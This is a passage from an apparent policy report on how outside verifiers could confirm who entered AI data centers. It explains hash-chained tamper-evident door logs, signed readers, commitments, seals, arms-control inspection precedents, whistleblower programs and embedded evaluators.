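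In a 2024 post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI expected AI data centers to need round-the-clock monitoring, two-person rules and bans on carrying data-bearing devices in or out. The post was a proposal for the industry, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's own sites work this way. Anthropic's 2025 report on its stricter security measures dealt mostly with software, such as requiring a second person's approval for access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy included visitor logs and entry restrictions among its basic measures.

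GAO publishes how many covert tests it ran on federal guards and how many the guards failed. None of these companies appears to publish those numbers for its data centers, or a count of the unauthorized entries it has found.

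## Giving evidence to a party that does not trust the operator

A rival state, or a regulator that suspects the operator, can't trust the operator's records to the extent that most auditors do. The operator owns the doors, the cameras and the servers that store the logs, and it pays the people who look after them. If it wanted to hide a visitor to Hall A, it could delete the badge record, replace an hour of footage and hand over files that agree with one another, so comparing the records would be little help.

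A distrustful verifier can ask the operator to keep records that nobody can later change without leaving a trace, or ask for partial control of the equipment that produces them. Both approaches make tampering evident but not impossible. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that this is the right standard for hardware that enforces rules on AI, and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The standard seems right for doors as well, since no operator can guarantee that a door will never be forced.

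### A log that reveals later edits

Tamper-evident logs rely on digests, or hashes, which are short strings that a program calculates from data. The same data always give the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one. For modern methods, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same digest.

In a chained log, the system calculates each entry's digest from the entry itself and the digest before it:

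*d*(*n*) = *H*( *d*(*n* − 1), *e*(*n*) )

Here *e*(*n*) is the *n*th entry, *d*(*n*) is its digest and *H* is the method used to calculate digests. Three entries from the night the disk disappeared serve as an example. Their digests are invented and shortened to four characters from the usual 64.

| Entry | Digest before it | Its own digest |
|---|---|---|
| 01:50:07, card 4417, granted | 51d0 | 7c1e |
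| 01:57:32, card 2093, refused | 7c1e | b240 |
| 02:04:40, card 3120, granted | b240 | 09fa |

At 02:05 the operator sends the latest digest, 09fa, to the verifier, who stores it. A week later, someone who wants to protect the cooling contractor changes his card number in the second entry from 2093 to 2039. The digests now come out differently:

| Entry | Digest before it | Its own digest |
|---|---|---|
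| 01:50:07, card 4417, granted | 51d0 | 7c1e |
| 01:57:32, card **2039**, refused | 7c1e | **e613** |
| 02:04:40, card 3120, granted | **e613** | **4d88** |

When the verifier asks for the log and repeats the calculation, it gets 4d88 instead of 09fa. Deleting the second entry or inserting another would also have changed the result. The mismatch proves that somebody altered the log, but it doesn't show which entry. If the operator had also lodged b240 at 01:58, the verifier would know that the change was in the second entry or earlier.

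The chain offers little protection without the lodged digest, because anyone who can edit the log can also recalculate every later digest and produce a perfectly consistent new chain. The operator can likewise rewrite anything recorded since it last sent a digest. If it sends one every hour on the hour and a disk disappears at 02:10, it has fifty minutes to alter the log. Sending one every minute would add very little data, since 1,440 digests of 32 bytes come to about 46 kilobytes a day.

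The verifier can also stop the operator from preparing a false log in advance. It sends a fresh random number at, say, 02:00, and the system adds it to the chain. Any digest that depends on that number must have been computed after 02:00. If the verifier receives such a digest by 02:05, the log entries between the number and the digest were added within those five minutes, whatever the operator's clock showed.

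If there are several verifiers, they should compare the digests they hold. Otherwise, an operator could keep one log for its customer and another for the regulator, each with a valid hash chain.

### Events that were never recorded

A chained log protects entries only after the system has written them. If someone tailgates or enters while the controller is down, the system writes no entry, and the chain shows no gap.

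A chained log protects false entries from alteration just as it protects true ones. When Linwei Ding's intern scanned Ding's badge three times while Ding was in China, Google's system recorded a valid badge at the right door. A chained log would have preserved those records unchanged, and a verifier might have trusted them more because of it.

An operator that plans ahead can therefore leave the chain alone and keep the event from reaching it. It can prop open a door on the pretext of maintenance, or enrol a visitor under an employee's name. To make this harder, the verifier has to begin its checks closer to the door.

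### Signed readers

In an ordinary system, the server accepts whatever the door controller sends, and an administrator who can write to the server can add a false entry. A reader that signs events keeps a secret key in a protected chip and uses it to add a signature to each event. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the event came from that reader and that nobody has changed it since. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes machines that sign data with their own keys in this way.

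The reader should also number its events. If the log skips from event 8,812 to 8,814, one is missing, and the operator has to explain why. If the reader had sent a signed message every minute, even when nobody was at the door, the fourteen-minute controller failure in Hall A's log would have shown up as fourteen missing messages. The door sensor needs a signing key too, because otherwise the verifier can trust the record of the card but has only the operator's word on whether the door opened.

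A signature shows which reader produced the event, but not where the reader was or who presented the card. The operator could move the reader to another door or present an absent employee's card. The verifier also has to know that nobody copied the reader's signing key before installation, so it matters who made the reader and who has handled it since. If the verifier supplies the reader, the operator will worry that it contains a microphone or a transmitter. Each side may therefore want to choose a few readers at random from a batch and take them apart before the rest are installed.

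### Showing only the entries the verifier selects

A full door log is valuable to a spy because it shows who has the most access, when only two of those people are on site, and when a vendor's engineer visits. An operator may therefore refuse to hand it over even if it has no visitor to hide.

A cryptographic commitment lets the operator fix the contents of a record without revealing them. Harack and colleagues describe how one party can commit to many pieces of data and then reveal only a small share, which the other party chooses. For a door log, the operator calculates a separate digest for each entry and builds the chain from those digests. The verifier can then hold the entire chain without seeing any names. The operator must commit before it knows which entries the verifier will ask for. When the verifier asks about an entry, the operator reveals it, and the verifier checks it against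 its digest.

Door entries need an extra precaution because they are easy to guess. With 400 cards and 86,400 seconds in a day, each door has only about 35 million possible combinations of card and time. An ordinary computer can quickly calculate the digests of all of them and find the ones that match. The system therefore adds a long secret random number to each entry before calculating its digest, and the operator discloses that number only when it reveals the entry.

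The operator can prove that an entry belongs to the chain without sending all of it. It can combine the digests in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one digest is left. To show that one entry was among the 219,000 in a year's log, it then needs to supply about 18 other digests, because 18 doublings cover that many entries.

For the night in Hall A, the verifier would want every log entry between the guards' search at 01:00 and the disk's disappearance at 02:10. The operator reveals the last entry before that period, the first one after it and everything in between. Their positions in the log prove that the operator has left none out. The verifier learns a few names instead of a year's worth, and has good evidence that the log contains no other entry for that time. It still doesn't know whether anyone entered the hall without being recorded.

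A random sample of entries will almost always miss a single intruder, so the verifier also needs to pick out suspicious entries, which it can't do if every field is secret. A reasonable compromise is to hide the name and leave the door and time readable.

Delaying disclosure can also make it less risky. Harack and colleagues discuss cryptographic escrow, in which a party commits to sensitive information now and reveals it later, with a delay that can shrink as the parties gain confidence. An operator could submit a digest of its access list every day and disclose the lists a year later, when many of the names and shifts are out of date. That would be too late to stop a theft, but it could deter an administrator from adding a name on Friday and removing it on Monday, because the weekend's list would eventually be disclosed.

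### Seals and shared cameras

IAEA inspectors have long left equipment in other people's buildings between visits. The simplest kind is a seal. The agency's traditional metal seals have a wire through them that holds a container or cabinet shut, and anyone who opens the container or cabinet has to cut the wire or damage the seal. Inspectors record unique marks inside each seal before use and compare them after removing it. Electronic seals pass light through a fibre-optic loop and record when somebody opens the loop.

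Seals could make it much easier to check the claim that nobody else was in a training hall. Suppose Hall A had six doors and staff used only one. With seals on the other five, the verifier needs continuous records for one door and only occasional inspections of the rest. A fire exit can have a seal too, if the seal breaks easily when someone pushes the door. A broken metal seal shows only that someone opened the door since the last inspection, so an electronic seal is better where the time of opening matters.

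Seals work badly on anything people have to open often. If technicians replace parts in five racks a day, they will break more than 1,800 seals a year, and someone the verifier trusts has to replace each one. A site could reduce the work by sealing only the monitoring equipment and the racks that seldom need repair.

Cameras need more protection because they have to keep working as well as stay sealed. The IAEA puts its cameras in sealed housings with backup power, and newer models digitally sign their images so that the agency can detect substituted ones. If the operator or another inspectorate also needs the images, it can share the equipment with the IAEA, provided that the agency can still draw its own conclusions.

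Iran has shown the limits of this arrangement. From February 2021 it let IAEA cameras continue recording at several nuclear sites but withheld the recordings. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The system worked in that the agency knew at once that it had lost its view, but the agency couldn't reconstruct what happened at those sites afterwards. Cameras give a verifier no way to make the operator switch them back on, so an agreement about a training facility would have to settle in advance what the verifier may conclude if one goes dark.

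### Votkinsk and Magna

Harack and colleagues note that agreements on nuclear weapons before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 relied on each side's own means of observation, such as satellites. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up an entire class of land-based missiles, and each stationed inspectors at the other's factory gates.

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and continued to assemble the longer-range SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Part of the SS-25 looked much like part of the SS-20, so a satellite picture of a canister leaving the plant could not show which missile was inside. The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant and watch its gate around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American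 Pershing II.

The inspectors at Votkinsk measured vehicles as they left and could ignore any too small to hold the relevant missile stage. For the rest, they checked the shipping declaration and took measurements. They later used an X-ray machine to image part of the missile through its canister, and they could have a limited number of canisters opened each year. They also patrolled the perimeter to check that nothing large left by another route. Monitoring under the INF Treaty lasted until 2001, and inspectors stayed under the START arms treaty until 2009.

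This is an encouraging precedent for monitoring a rival's building, because the inspectors got evidence about what left the factory while the host kept its interior private. But the method depended on missiles being too large for a worker to conceal, so the inspectors did not need to establish who each worker was. A disk with a copy of the model weights fits in a pocket, and inspectors could not tell by sight which person leaving the building was carrying it.

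People also go in and out of a busy data hall hundreds of times a day, whereas large missile canisters left Votkinsk rarely enough for inspectors to check each one. To identify these people, inspectors would need a list of names and a way to recognise faces, so the host would have to give a foreign government a directory of its most trusted staff.

IAEA surveillance has a similar bias towards objects. A camera over a spent fuel pool can take a picture every few minutes because moving a heavy cask takes far longer than that. But a person can enter and leave between pictures. If a camera takes one picture every five minutes and someone is in the room for four minutes, there is a one in five chance that no picture shows them.

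Gate monitoring would therefore work well for racks, chips and replacement parts, which are bulky or have serial numbers, but less well for people. It might provide a trustworthy count of people without naming them if both sides controlled the sensor in an access control vestibule. A jointly built device could also compare each face with a list the operator had committed to and report only whether there was a match. But both sides would then have to trust the device and whoever had put the faces on the list.

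### What the AI proposals say about people

Researchers have proposed many ways to verify an international agreement on AI. Most deal with chips and computations, but several depend on keeping people out of a room or on what the people inside are willing to report.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate the feasibility of dozens of mechanisms in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The number of years is their estimate of how long it would take to design and introduce the mechanism.

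| Measure | Rating | What it would add on presence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection to count chips | High, under 1 year | Little; shows what was there during the visit |
| Jointly monitored perimeter and gates | High, under 2 years | A record of crossings that the operator can't quietly change |
| Tamper-evident seals and video for chips | High, 1–5 years | Evidence that someone touched the hardware, perhaps with a picture |
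| Whistleblower programs | High, under 1 year | Reports of visits that no device recorded |
| Interviews with staff | High, under 1 year | Explanations of gaps and contradictions |
| Tracking key experts | High, under 1 year | Where specialists work, more than which rooms they enter |
| Data center that both sides trust | Medium, 1–6 years | A small site where both sides could control entry |

These ratings are less promising than they look. Scher and Thiergart assume political will on the scale of the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. A "high" rating mainly means that the technology exists, not that a rival state would agree to the measure or that the measure would catch a state determined to cheat. They cite START as a precedent for jointly monitored gates, which they recommend chiefly to stop chips from leaving. They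 also want inspectors to have access to cameras inside data centers, or more likely to install their own, but would point the cameras mainly at the chips.

Harack and colleagues are much more doubtful about monitoring people. They consider it extremely difficult in general for a state to prove that it manages its staff as agreed and that no additional personnel are present, which is close to the claim that nobody else was in the hall. The difficulty is that a state can always produce records about the people it has declared but can't easily prove that there are no others. A verifier can check a count of chips against the known output of a few factories, but has no comparable total for the people who might enter the hall.

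Harack and colleagues conclude that monitoring key personnel is probably infeasible, whereas Scher and Thiergart rate tracking key experts as highly feasible. The conclusions differ partly because Scher and Thiergart ask whether the tools exist, while Harack and colleagues ask whether a hostile state could get around them. The second question matters more to a verifier facing such a state.

Harack and colleagues also consider using AI systems to watch key staff continuously. Such a system would have the same problem with undeclared people, and it would be a very valuable target for spies. They suggest that verifiers may do better to monitor the computers. This makes sense for an agreement about what a company trains, but it helps less with a stolen disk or a device planted behind a rack, where someone's presence is the violation or a necessary part of it.

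*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification for large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use outside devices, one to intercept the data that chips exchange and the other to measure things like their power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Ideally, each layer could verify compliance alone, so a state would have to defeat all six to hide a violation.

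The six layers don't include door records, but the technical layers also depend on controlling who can enter. A device that intercepts traffic between chips is useless if someone can get in and rewire it. Baker and colleagues therefore want tamper-proof enclosures, and they want the data analysed on small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Verifying presence is more realistic at such a cluster than at a large training site. It would have few staff and few reasons for outsiders to enter, so both sides could watch every door and know everyone who is allowed in. Scher and Thiergart suggest staffing such a site with people who have limited outside contact.

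The proposal most closely related to door records is in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a short conference talk by Onni Aarne of IAPS (Aarne, 2025). It starts from attestation, which lets a chip prove to outsiders that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. A related technology, confidential computing, can prove what code is running in a protected part of a chip. Aarne would extend these proofs to the entire data center and combine them with access controls that outsiders can verify and tamper-evident cameras that they can view.

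Combining chip attestation with door logs and cameras could close gaps that each leaves. Suppose a server's attestation changes at 02:10 because someone has replaced a component. The chip's record can prove that the change happened, but not who made it. It also gives an exact time to check in the door log and camera footage, which can narrow down who was there. If the attestation doesn't change all night, an unexplained visitor is less worrying, though they may have taken something or attached a device that the chips can't detect.

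Aarne gives no feasibility rating. He says that much of the technology exists in separate pieces, but the protocols and physical security still need research. He adds that nobody can require such a system or write an agreement about it until there are precise standards. One standard would have to define what counts as a complete record of a door's use.

### Inspectors as a security risk

The more a verifier sees, the more it can learn that has nothing to do with the agreement. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack him. Outside observers may be unable to tell whether a state is protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a violation.

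They are fairly optimistic about inspecting data centers. An inspector who walks through one using only her own senses will see the layout, machines and cables, which are mostly what she came to check. She can't read model weights by looking at a rack. They advise states to keep AI hardware away from military equipment so that she doesn't see anything more sensitive on the way.

This addresses the operator's worry about what an inspector might see, but the operator may worry more about what she might leave behind, such as a cable that lets someone control a computer remotely. The rooms that most need inspecting, such as the SL5 draft's Red Zones, also have the strictest limits on outsiders.

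People who test models for developers bring related risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British defence think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts to list seven of them, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that persists. The last two also apply to physical entry, since someone could steal an evaluator's card, or the card could still work after her contract ends.

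The Chemical Weapons Convention uses managed access to limit what inspectors learn. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and put away papers that have nothing to do with the inspection. The host can also let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them. In a data hall, the host could cover labels and screens while leaving every door and every person in view. The host shouldn't be able to declare a whole room off limits on the day of the inspection, because an extra person could be in it.

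Hosts can usually also object to individual inspectors. This lets them exclude suspected spies, but they can also use it to exclude the best inspectors. In 2023, Iran withdrew its approval for several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. A limit on the number of refusals, or a large pool of approved inspectors, would make the right to object harder to abuse.

The host also benefits if inspectors can arrive unannounced only when they have a reason. Harack and colleagues caution that a state might demand such a "challenge inspection" to enter a site for reasons unrelated to the agreement. However, some surprise is essential for verifying who is present, because an operator with a week's notice can remove an unauthorised person from the hall and alter the access list.

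### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work in the building may know about a visitor whom no device recorded. An inspector could interview the two custodians on duty separately and ask who else came in, how long the door was open and why the guard used a key. If their accounts differ, she knows which footage to request. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple and note that they have precedents. Interviews are less useful, however, if people involved in a violation can lie without being caught. Better lie detectors might help, though Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

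Whistleblower programs could be ready sooner than most of the hardware. Scher and Thiergart propose protecting people who report violations, such as by guaranteeing them asylum, and giving them reporting channels that work even under intense state surveillance. Baker and colleagues say how well these programs work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends on how many people know about it and how likely each is to report it. If ten people know and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is roughly 65 percent. If only two custodians know that a stranger was in the hall, the chance falls to 19 percent. If the operator chooses ten staff so loyal that each has only a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance is about 10 percent. A secret project with hundreds of people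 is therefore much more exposed to whistleblowers than a single visit at night.

A cautious state could limit what a whistleblower reveals. Harack and colleagues imagine staff who regularly travel to a secure neutral place, where each transmits as little as a single yes or no, and the organisers combine the answers before anyone sees them. That protects other secrets and makes it harder to identify the person who answered yes. It also makes a mistaken answer harder to investigate, because the verifier can't ask the person who gave it what they saw. If 200 honest people each answer yes by mistake one time in 200, the verifier should expect one mistaken yes per round on average.

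The state can also hide the violation from everyone in the program, or threaten their families. Harack and colleagues therefore expect whistleblowing to be useful in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but don't rely on it for militaries or secret government projects. A commercial training site in a democracy falls somewhere between these. Its staff are freer to speak than soldiers, but their contracts and the value of their shares may still keep them quiet.

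### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to letting them work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls and an external auditor.

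None of these promises should be read as including entry to a data hall. An evaluator can be embedded in a San Francisco office and test models every day without seeing the building in Texas where the chips are. An auditor of internal controls may read the access policy without receiving any door records. Until a developer or its evaluators say which places the evaluators can enter and which records they can read, an outsider should treat both kinds of access as unconfirmed.

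Work on evaluators' access has mostly concerned models. Under the EU's code of practice, developers commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources, but Hurel and colleagues point out that "sufficient" has no agreed meaning. They sort evaluators' access into seven types, from a model's answers to the computing infrastructure. The infrastructure type comes closest to covering the building, but the information they list under it is about servers, networks, power and cooling, and doesn't include badge records or camera footage.

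An embedded evaluator could help considerably in verifying who is present, if her terms allowed it. She could hold digests of the door log, so the developer couldn't rewrite it without her noticing. She could also visit the hall unannounced, count the people in it and compare them with the log. But if the developer rents the hall, its promises to her may not bind the hall's operator, which would have to agree separately to let her in and give her its records.
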